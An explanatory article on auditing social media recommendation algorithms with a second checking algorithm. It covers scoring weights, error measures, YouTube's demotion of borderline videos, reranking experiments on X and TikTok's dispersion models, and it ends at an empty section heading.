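# Using a second algorithm to audit platform recommendation algorithms: what it can check and where human review is needed

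## How recommendation algorithms work and what a second algorithm would check

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, selects and orders the posts, videos and adverts each person sees on a social media platform. One proposal for supervising recommenders is to build a separate algorithm, a checker, that examines a recommender's inputs, its outputs or its effects on users. The checker flags what seems wrong, and people make the final judgement.

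Samantha Bradshaw, a researcher on the University of Oxford's computational propaganda project, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons on 2 October 2018 that a second algorithm could be very beneficial in supporting human decisions, but that a human should make the final one because so many of the decisions were nuanced. Nobody, she said, could "sprinkle magic artificial intelligence dust" on the problem. She was answering Raj Saini, a Liberal member, who said social media companies had themselves proposed "a separate algorithm to police the algorithms they're using" and asked how feasible that was (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2018). The committee was studying the breach of personal information involving Facebook and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

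Her opening statement that morning gave an example of the kind of error she meant. Germany had passed a law, NetzDG, that fines platforms over the content they carry. Soon after it took effect, platforms removed racist comments by a far-right politician, but also satire and posts by people who had called the comments racist.

Saini had asked about policing algorithms. Bradshaw's answer covered two different jobs, "reviewing and auditing algorithms" and reviewing "this content". A reviewer can tell from a post whether it breaks a rule, but not whether the recommender has shown two hundred like it to one teenager. Elizabeth Dubois of the University of Ottawa, who testified beside Bradshaw, drew a related distinction between allowing content to exist on a platform and being responsible for what appears at the top of people's newsfeeds. Dubois wanted regular audits of algorithms, modeled on financial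 audits. The committee's December 2018 report, *Democracy Under Threat*, recommended giving a new or existing regulator the authority to audit algorithms, but did not specify a method.

### The recommendation pipeline

Most large recommenders gather candidate items, score each one by the reactions it is likely to draw, and then re-order the resulting list. Meta's engineers described this process for Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for something new, in *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023).

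Gathering has to be quick because the pool holds billions of items. Explore draws on several sources, some as simple as a list of trending posts. A more complex source uses two neural networks, called the "two towers". One turns data about a user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training makes the two lists similar when the user is likely to engage with the post, so the system can find candidates by looking up the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's.

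The sources together supply a few thousand candidates. A light model narrows these down, and a heavier model estimates the probability that the user will click on each of the best 100, like it or ask to see less of its kind. The light model is trained to match the heavy model's ranking, so a slant in the heavy model is likely to appear in the light one too.

The last stage is re-ordering, when Meta can remove or lower items based on "integrity-related scores", which estimate whether an item is harmful. It can also apply simple rules, such as never showing two posts by the same author in a row. The system therefore already includes a second algorithm that checks the recommender's choices, at least in this narrow form. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that another, automated moderation, scans content before any candidates are gathered and may block it or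 label it as borderline so that later stages demote it.

X (formerly Twitter) uses the same design. xAI's *x-algorithm* repository has one source for posts from accounts the user follows and another for posts from accounts they don't, and a single model ranks both sets together.

### The scoring formula

The heavy model produces several probabilities for each item, and the system has to turn them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum. Meta writes it with clicks, likes and "see less"; with shares and long views added, it looks like this:

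Score = W_like × P(like) + W_share × P(share) + W_view × P(long view) − W_less × P(see less)

Each P is a predicted probability for one user and one item. Each W is a weight that the company chooses.

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a share and 1 for a long view, with "see less" left out for now. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and post B is an angry political clip.

- Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.60
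- Post B: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.95

The clip ranks first. If the company cuts the share weight from 10 to 1, the photograph scores 0.51 and the clip 0.41, so the photograph ranks first. The company could also keep the share weight at 10 and subtract the chance that the user asks to see less of a post, with a weight of 20. If that chance is 1% for the photograph and 3% for the clip, the photograph scores 0.40 and the clip 0.35, so the photograph ranks first again. The posts and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

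The weights that platforms use can be very uneven. In the working weights that X published on 13 August 2026, copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). After Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, it weighted them five times as heavily as a like. Meßmer and Degeling recount that critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users received less problematic material when Facebook reversed it.

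The sum has no term for whether a post is true, lawful or good for the viewer. Those concerns affect the ranking through filters applied before and after scoring, or indirectly through the sum's negative terms. Predicted reactions are also an imperfect guide to what people want, because a formula that counts replies also counts angry ones. A Stanford-led study of X found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

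### Many models, changing often

A platform runs many recommendation algorithms. YouTube alone has at least six features that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and Meßmer and Degeling note that each has its own development team and objectives. Instagram was using more than 1,000 models when Meta published *Journey to 1000 models* in 2025. Separate models rank comments, notifications and suggestions of friends to tag, and each stage of each pipeline may have experimental versions running alongside the main one.

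Meta had so many models that, before it built a central registry, its engineers could not keep track of which were in production. An engineer responding to a fault had to ask around to learn what the model did. The company now launches more than ten models a week on Instagram. Retraining is even more frequent, and for Explore, Meta can update its neural networks every hour as new data arrive. Hundreds of adjustable settings also affect the outcome there.

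Meta also monitors these models automatically, but what the monitoring can detect depends on the standard it applies. Its "model stability" measure compares predicted reactions with real ones, and a model counts as stable only if all its predictions stay within a healthy range. This is a useful check on whether a model predicts behaviour accurately, but it would also pass a model that very accurately predicts that a distressed user will watch another distressing video.

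Outsiders can learn only part of how a recommendation algorithm works from its published code. When X released code in January 2026, it wrote in the documentation that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A large neural network had replaced them. An auditor who reads the code will find the weights in the scoring formula, but no line that explains why one user's feed fills with a particular kind of post, because that depends on what the network has learned from behavioural data. Models are also growing. According to Meta (2026), the system that has ranked adverts on Instagram since late 2025 is built to scale to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

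X's August 2026 release went further and included the filters for problematic content. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X's Keith Coleman said the purpose was to let people audit and criticise the ranking code. Bradshaw had warned the Canadian committee that a whole industry exists to game algorithms once they become public. Something similar has happened with X, where Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, posts lists of what the algorithm "likes" for people who want a larger audience. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. This is one person's reading of a large body of code, but if it is right, an audit of the August formula was out of date within weeks.

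### What an audit is

An audit is a structured test of whether a system meets a stated standard, with a reported result, but in practice people use the word more loosely. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, uses it to cover reading governance documents, testing an algorithm's outputs and inspecting its inner workings. The regulators warn that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can give advice but not assurance, and this limit applies to any checker. Financial auditors can test the books against accounting rules, but there is no comparable rule for how much content about dieting is too much for a fifteen-year-old.

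Meßmer and Degeling propose a way to get from a vague worry to something an auditor can test. Their process has four steps:

- Plan: understand the platform and decide who should take part, including the people affected.
- Define scenarios: turn an abstract risk into a hypothesis about a particular group, harm and part of the platform.
- Measure: choose a test that fits the scenario, from code inspection to user surveys.
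- Evaluate: report the result so that others can reproduce it, and recommend remedies.

The second step matters most because it makes a broad risk specific enough to test. "Harm to mental well-being" is too broad, but "The timeline shows a young adult in a personal crisis an excessive amount of content about self-harm" is close to testable, although somebody still has to decide what counts as excessive. Meßmer and Degeling wrote with the EU's Digital Services Act in mind, since it requires very large platforms to undergo audits. They feared "audit-washing", in which a platform uses a weak audit to make its practices look legitimate.

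### Three jobs for a checker

A checker can do three quite different things, and "a second algorithm" might mean any of them.

An item check scores one post, video or advert at a time against a rule. Meta's integrity scores work this way. The check can run before anyone sees the item, and the platform can easily act on the result by demoting the item, removing it or sending it to a human reviewer. Bradshaw's remark about humans reviewing content applies best to this kind of check.

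Pattern checks examine the combined effect of many recommendations on a person or group. An item check will pass fifty weight-loss videos if each one is harmless on its own and breaks no rule. Together, the fifty may still be a problem, depending on who received them and over what period, so the checker needs viewing histories as well as content. Meta's rule against consecutive posts by one author is a very simple control on a pattern, though its purpose is variety. The self-harm scenario above requires a much more demanding control.

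The remaining job is to test the whole recommender from the outside by varying what goes in and recording what comes out. The auditor can use software to run test accounts and record what the recommender shows them, as the *Wall Street Journal* did in 2021 with 100 automated accounts on TikTok. An auditor can also compare groups of real users. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one and found that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). Judging posts one at a time could not have revealed this. Such a finding calls for a decision about the system's design rather than the removal of a particular post, and the person who makes that decision is unlikely to be a content moderator.

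### Who runs the checker

Platforms are best placed to run a second algorithm because they hold the viewing histories and the model outputs, and have the power to change both. A check that must act on a post before it appears would also be hard to run anywhere else. However, a platform that runs its own audit is judging its own product. Dubois told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that self-regulation by the large platforms was insufficient because they had reacted to problems rather than anticipated them.

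Hired auditors are further removed from the company being audited, but that company usually pays them, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality. Regulators can compel disclosure. Britain's competition authority, for example, can demand data and code from a business. The forum also cites a case in which Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Researchers and journalists are the most independent of the companies but have the least access. Companies are often reluctant to cooperate with them, and researchers and journalists risk legal sanctions if they scrape data, so they tend to test the recommender from outside.

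### Measuring a checker's errors

Any checker makes mistakes, no matter who runs it, and a few measures describe them. For example, a hypothetical checker scans 10,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule. It gives every post a score and flags those above a threshold. Human reviewers then check all 10,000 posts, and their verdicts count as correct in the table.

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
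|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the checker flags, which here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless posts that it doesn't flag, which is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is only 90 out of 585, or about 15%. If the platform removed everything the checker flagged, about 85% of the removals would be wrong.

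The cause is the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule, which is 1% here. Harmless posts outnumber posts that break the rule by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 67% at a base rate of 10% and under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples break the rule is therefore a poor guide to how the checker will perform on a live platform. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall.

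Simple agreement is misleading for the same reason. In the table the checker and the reviewers agree on 9,495 posts, or 95%. A checker that flagged nothing at all would agree with them on 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the checker had assigned its 585 flags at random, it would still have agreed with the reviewers on about 93.3% of posts. It actually agreed on 95.0%, so its kappa is (0.950 − 0.933) / (1 − 0.933), or about 0.25. The checker that flags nothing scores 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two human reviewers. That agreement matters here because the table treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, and the figures taken from it would change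 if a second team marked different posts.

These measures suit item checks, where each post gets a verdict that a person can confirm or reject. They can also be used for pattern checks once someone has decided which viewing histories count as harmful. A test of the whole recommender usually has no flagged items to count, and its result is the difference between what two sets of accounts were shown.

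## Checking each item before it is recommended

An item check, such as the one that produces Meta's integrity scores, estimates how likely each item is to break a rule. The platform uses the estimate to decide whether to recommend the item as usual, rank it lower or leave it out.

### From post to decision

The input usually includes more than the post itself. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, built a checker for conspiracy videos that used four kinds of text:

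- the transcript
- the title, description and tags
- the top 200 comments
- ratings of how toxic, threatening or incoherent those comments were, which came from Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments

A small classifier turned each of four inputs into a number, and a formula combined the numbers into one score between 0 and 1. The formula gave 52% of the weight to the comments and another 12% to the ratings of their tone, but only 14% to the transcript.

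A check that runs before anyone has seen the video would be missing nearly two thirds of the evidence, because a new upload has no comments. Faddoul and colleagues studied videos already in circulation, but a platform that screens new uploads has to rely more on the content or check again once people have reacted.

A score is most useful if it can be read as a probability. Faddoul and colleagues labelled 340 videos by hand and found that the scores matched reality fairly well. About 70% of the videos that scored around 0.7, for example, were conspiratorial. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker had a precision of 78% and a recall of 86%. However, the researchers had picked the videos so that their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a live platform, most videos would score near 0, and precision and recall could be quite different.

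The platform also has to decide what each score leads to. It might withhold anything with a harm probability above 0.9 and leave anything below 0.02 alone. Between those thresholds it can demote items by degrees, for example with this formula:

Adjusted score = score × (1 − 0.6 × probability of harm)

Suppose the recommender scores item A at 0.80 and item B at 0.60, and the checker estimates the probability of harm at 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B.

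- Item A: 0.80 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56
- Item B: 0.60 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.58

Item B now ranks first instead of item A. The result is sensitive to the checker's estimate, because A would have stayed ahead with a harm probability of 0.45. A would also have stayed ahead if the company had chosen a value below about 0.54 instead of 0.6.

The formula removes at most 60% of an item's score, so a very engaging item can still outrank harmless ones despite a high harm probability. For example, an item with a score of 0.90 and a harm probability of 0.85 drops to 0.44, still above a harmless item that scored 0.40. A platform that wants to keep such items out of people's feeds needs a lower threshold for withholding or a stronger penalty.

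The probability also leaves out how bad the harm would be. A 50% chance that a post is rude matters less than a 50% chance that it sells a fake cancer cure, so it makes sense to set thresholds and penalties separately for each rule.

### False alarms

When few items break a rule, most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 items (0.5%) break a rule. A checker with 90% recall flags 4,500 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 995,000 items, it adds 9,950 wrong flags. Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are right, a precision of 31%.

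To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the checker could wrongly flag only 500 harmless items. That is about one in 2,000, compared with one in 100 in the example.

The table shows how moving the threshold might change the results for the same million items. The middle row repeats the example above, and the error rates in the other rows are also invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
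|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 4,900 | 49,750 | 100 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 500 | 31% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 995 | 2,000 | 75% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged items. If the platform withheld everything flagged at the middle threshold, it would hide more than twice as many harmless items as harmful ones. Demoting flagged items instead would do less damage to each harmless one, but the people who posted them might never notice and so wouldn't complain. A low threshold is useful for choosing which items a better model or a person should check.

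### Trained classifiers and models that read a policy

Platforms can choose between two main kinds of item checker. The older kind is a trained classifier. Developers label thousands of examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and the classifier learns to tell them apart from those examples alone, without being given the written rule. Faddoul and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,100 videos, and "they" was one of the words in the comments that best identified a conspiracy video.

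The newer kind is a language model that takes a written policy and an item and checks whether the item breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one that anyone can download and run. It comes in two sizes and returns its reasoning along with a verdict. A video game forum, for instance, could write a policy on posts about cheating and apply it without collecting any examples.

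| | Trained classifier | Language model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | Low | High |
| Speed | Fast enough to check everything | Often too slow to check everything |
| Changing the rule | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the policy |
| New kinds of harm | Needs enough examples first | Can start from a description |
| Explanation | Usually only a score | Written reasoning, which can be wrong |

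The language model's main advantage is that its rule is easy to change. OpenAI has an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But safety reasoning can take a lot of computing power, and in some launches OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total for it.

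The newer method is not always more accurate. In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, 43.2%. Accuracy on any single policy would be higher.

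OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of gpt-oss-safeguard with a dedicated trained classifier, but it acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can perform better. A platform with a stable rule and plenty of labelled data may therefore have little reason to switch to a language model. The case for a language model is stronger when a harm is new or the rule changes often, although that doesn't show how well the model judges nuanced content.

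The gpt-oss-safeguard models work only with text, so they can check a video only through a transcript or a description from another model. Their reasoning can also include statements that don't reflect the policy, so a reviewer can't assume it accurately explains why a model flagged an item.

These results are for 2025 models. The following spring, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies on teenage safety, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

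### Running a cheap model first

Platforms can combine the two kinds of checker by having a small, fast classifier scan everything and a model that needs more compute review only what the classifier flags. OpenAI does this for content about biology and self-harm, with Safety Reasoner as the second model.

With the low threshold in the table above, a classifier that needs little compute would pass on 54,650 of the million items, including 4,900 of the 5,000 that break the rule. If a model that needs more compute then correctly flags 92% of those 4,900 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items passed on, it produces 4,508 correct flags and 995 false alarms, a precision of 82%. The first classifier alone, with the middle threshold, found almost as many harmful items but raised ten times as many false alarms.

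If the expensive model costs 100 times as much per item, the combined system costs about 6% as much as running the expensive model on everything. The first model needs high recall, because the second never examines the items it misses. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because the harmless items that reach the second model are the ones that look most like violations, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

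Platforms can also reduce the number of checks by reusing results. A platform has to predict separately for each person whether they will like a post, but whether the post breaks a rule doesn't usually depend on who sees it. One check can therefore be used for every feed in which the post appears.

Even so, the slower model may not finish checking an item before it is recommended. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and steps in later if the model finds something unsafe. On a social media platform, some harmful posts would therefore circulate for a while before the platform demoted them.

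### YouTube's borderline videos

The best-known use of demotion began on 25 January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer misleading videos and fewer "borderline" ones, which came close to breaking its rules. Its examples were videos that promoted fake miracle cures, said the earth was flat or made false claims about the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its content.

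According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), up to nine outside evaluators used public guidelines to rate each video in the sample. Medical doctors assessed videos about specific treatments. YouTube then used the evaluators' consensus to build models that could review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the changes had cut US watch time from recommendations of borderline content by more than 50%. By December, the reported reduction was 70%, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. YouTube had extended the changes to every market by March 2021, with the goal of keeping views of borderline content from such recommendations below 0.5%.

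Faddoul and colleagues tested these claims from outside YouTube. Between October 2018 and February 2020, they collected more than 8 million recommendations that followed videos from over 1,000 news and information channels. Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% at their lowest, around the start of June 2019, before becoming more common again. When they gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos, the share of conspiracy videos at the end of the study was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

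That could still be consistent with YouTube's 70% figure. The company measured watch time, while the researchers counted recommendations to a viewer with no history on the site and used their own definition of a conspiracy video. They rarely found recommendations for the three topics YouTube had named in its announcement, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. This suggests the company may have concentrated on the topics that drew the most publicity.

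Demotion on one platform can also affect others. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) studied how often people posted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified gradually declined on both sites, but Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialised in conspiracy theories. Buntain and colleagues suggest that creators and audiences may have been adapting. Because YouTube didn't disclose which videos it had demoted, they couldn't establish the cause, and outsiders couldn't count the false alarms.

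Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, followed YouTube's recommendations on coronavirus, feminism and beauty for six weeks in spring 2020. They found that YouTube boosted established news outlets, as it had said it would, but still recommended misleading and controversial videos. More recently, Google and YouTube have referred less to misinformation in their risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*.

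### A field experiment on X

YouTube's figures show that demotion can change what people watch, but not whether it changes what they think or feel. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested, without X's cooperation, whether hostile political posts on the platform affect how people feel about supporters of the other party.

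The 1,256 people who completed the study installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. The server re-ordered the posts and sent them back, which added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. The participants were American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% politics or social issues. They joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign.

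*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, describes how the researchers checked posts with a cheap model followed by a more expensive one. A small classifier picked out the political posts. Its recall was about 90% against human labels, so it probably missed around one political post in ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fast and inexpensive language model, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each post the classifier selected. The questions included whether the post expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, whether it supported political violence, and whether it opposed cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if at least four answers were yes.

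If GPT-3.5 Turbo took more than eight seconds to answer a question, the system treated the answer as no. The researchers accepted missing some hostile posts to avoid making people wait.

Two experiments ran side by side for ten days. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, participants were randomly assigned to see either their normal feed or an altered one. In one experiment, with 727 people, the altered feed had the hostile posts moved down. In the other, with 529 people, it had extra hostile posts, taken from the feeds of participants with the same political leaning.

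The number of places a post moved down was its position times its number of yes answers times ten. A post in third place with five yes answers would move down 150 places. People could still reach it if they scrolled far enough. "We didn't remove anything," said Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, who told Northeastern University that removing posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

Before the changes began, about 11% of the posts in people's feeds were hostile by this definition. Demotion cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

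| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth, day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in warmth, surveys in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |

All changes are relative to people who kept their normal feed. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effect of demotion on the final survey could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. But the two experiments moved people's feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

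Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes to about three years of the long-term trend in how Americans feel about the other party. But people reported these changes a day after a one-week experiment, and they may not last as the long-term trend has. People also said they felt less angry and sad in surveys that appeared in their feeds while hostile posts were being demoted, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

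The effect on people's use of X is less certain. People whose feeds had posts demoted spent an average of 42.2 minutes a day on the site, compared with 46.8 minutes for those with normal feeds. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a drop in use that would matter to a company that sells advertising.

The experiment measured the effect of moving the posts that the language model flagged, but did not test whether each flag was correct. The model classed about 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. The gap could reflect a real difference between the feeds or a bias in the model, and a platform using the same check would need to find out which.

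The study also covered only people who used X in a desktop browser during an election campaign. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 desktop users for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and compared five algorithms with the platforms' own ranking. Some of the algorithms promoted constructive posts or added news, and one also demoted toxic posts.

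On average, the five algorithms reduced the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the result on X, but part of the 1.5-point reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The larger study found no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy between the parties.

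The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones significantly reduced hostility between the parties, while the version that only promoted constructive posts did not. The gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't clear that demotion helped. Adding news from a range of reliable sources reduced hostility about as much without demoting anything, although people in that group reported worse experiences on the platforms.

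## Checking the overall pattern of what people are shown

A pattern check looks at everything one person has seen, or at everyone who has seen one advert. This means it can find harm caused by repetition, such as a long run of dieting videos. Item checks can't find this harm because each video is acceptable on its own.

### Measuring a single feed

A simple pattern measure is the share of a person's last n videos that are on one theme:

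Theme share = number of the last n videos on the theme / n

Suppose a platform sets n at 50 and flags any feed in which dieting and body image make up more than 30%. It also runs an item check that leaves alone any video with a harm probability below 0.02. One user's last 50 videos might look like this:

| Theme | Videos | Highest harm probability | Item check | Theme share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
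| Dieting and body image | 32 | 0.015 | Pass | 64% |
| Football | 8 | 0.003 | Pass | 16% |
| Comedy | 6 | 0.010 | Pass | 12% |
| Cooking | 4 | 0.001 | Pass | 8% |

The feed fails the pattern check even though all 50 videos pass the item check. A more accurate item checker would make no difference, because none of the 32 videos breaks a rule and even a perfect checker would score each of them 0.

Somebody has to choose n, the number of recent videos to check, and the choice can change the result greatly. If a user sees 180 varied videos and then 20 about dieting, the theme share is 100% when n is 20 and 10% when n is 200. A short window catches sudden runs but also flags people with a passing interest, while a long window can miss a run that lasts only one evening.

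The definition of a theme matters too. If break-ups, loneliness and grief are separate themes, a feed could contain 25% of each and never reach the 30% limit, although three quarters of it would be sad. A single limit can't suit every theme either. A football fan probably doesn't mind a feed that is 64% football, and someone recovering from an eating disorder may value videos by other people in recovery. Software can count the videos, but people have to decide beforehand which themes need a limit and how high it should be. Those decisions then apply to millions of feeds that no person will review.

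The platform also has to measure each person's feed separately, because averages hide extreme cases. If sad posts make up 70% of the feed for 10 users in every 1,000 and an average of 4.3% for the other 990, the overall average is only 5%.

A classifier usually assigns the themes, and it makes mistakes. If it recognises a fraction r of the videos on a theme and wrongly includes a fraction f of the rest, the share it reports will on average be:

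Reported share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

With r at 80% and f at 5%, the classifier would report a share of about 53% for the feed in the table, well above the limit. A classifier too weak to justify removing individual videos may therefore be good enough for a pattern check. This holds only if its errors are scattered. If people who post about extreme dieting adopt a code word that the classifier doesn't detect, it could miss almost the whole run.

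When a feed reaches the limit for a theme, the platform can stop recommending videos on that theme until the share falls. If the limit is three videos in any ten, the recommender would check the last nine videos before choosing the tenth. If three of them were about dieting, it would skip any dieting video and take the next candidate. The platform doesn't have to remove the skipped videos, so other users can still see them.

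### TikTok's dispersion models

TikTok checks for patterns in its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that opens with the app. Its "dispersion" models are meant to keep the feed from showing a series of similar videos on themes that don't break TikTok's rules but could become a problem with repetition. These themes include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives, according to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026).

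In the risk report it published in 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, TikTok describes the models and acknowledges that repeated viewing may affect people's well-being even when every video follows the rules. But it doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found only a statement that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". An outsider therefore can't tell whether the models take effect after three similar videos or thirty.

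TikTok doesn't publish a direct measure of the models' effect either. It rates the risks of online engagement, which include repeated exposure, as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. It bases the lower rating partly on the number of videos it removed. Following user reports between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under the one on dangerous activities and challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals isn't evidence of whether dispersion works.

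The report also states that about 2.6 million users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. This shows how many people used the filters, but not whether their feeds changed.

A direct measure would compare the share of each theme in what is shown to users with dispersion and users without it. TikTok has run similar experiments on other safety tools. Chapman and Steinberg cite an expert report from US litigation in which tests of screen-time tools found that they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Other court documents indicate that TikTok's leadership would accept a fall of no more than 5% in the time people spent on the app. Most of these documents became public through the plaintiffs, and the companies say they haven't had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. If the documents are accurate, TikTok had a numerical limit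 on how much a safety tool could reduce use, but it has published no limit on repetition.

### The users who didn't get the safer feed

TikTok compared users with and without its protection against repetition, according to a confidential company document that Bloomberg described on 4 August 2026 (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). When TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding people with harmful content, it kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to test whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

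The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok wrote the document in March 2023, after journalists had asked about teenage safety. It reviewed the 7,563 videos Nasca had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but didn't break the rules, while almost 10% did break them.

By these figures, even a perfect item check would have changed little. It would have removed only the videos that broke the rules, and about 81% of the remaining videos would have been sad. According to the document, the other protection was absent because of the experiment, in which TikTok had deliberately left its measures against filter bubbles switched off for his account. The document can't establish how different his feed would have been with that protection, or whether the difference would have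 changed what happened.

The case also shows a weakness in measuring only the share of sad videos. He saw an average of 540 videos a day, so a rule that allowed one sad video in every four would still have let through 135 a day. A platform that wants to protect its heaviest users may also need to limit the number of sad videos.

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok on 19 August to ask why its control groups had included minors (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). TikTok had described checks on individual items when it told Bloomberg that it continued to invest significantly in safety, including detection systems and teams that remove rule-breaking content.

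Control groups are a standard way to find out whether a feature works, and TikTok would have had trouble measuring the effect of dispersion without one. But the company could have run a shorter test, left minors out or measured how much repetition the feature prevented. In Bloomberg's account, the outcome of interest was how much people used the app.

### The European Commission's findings

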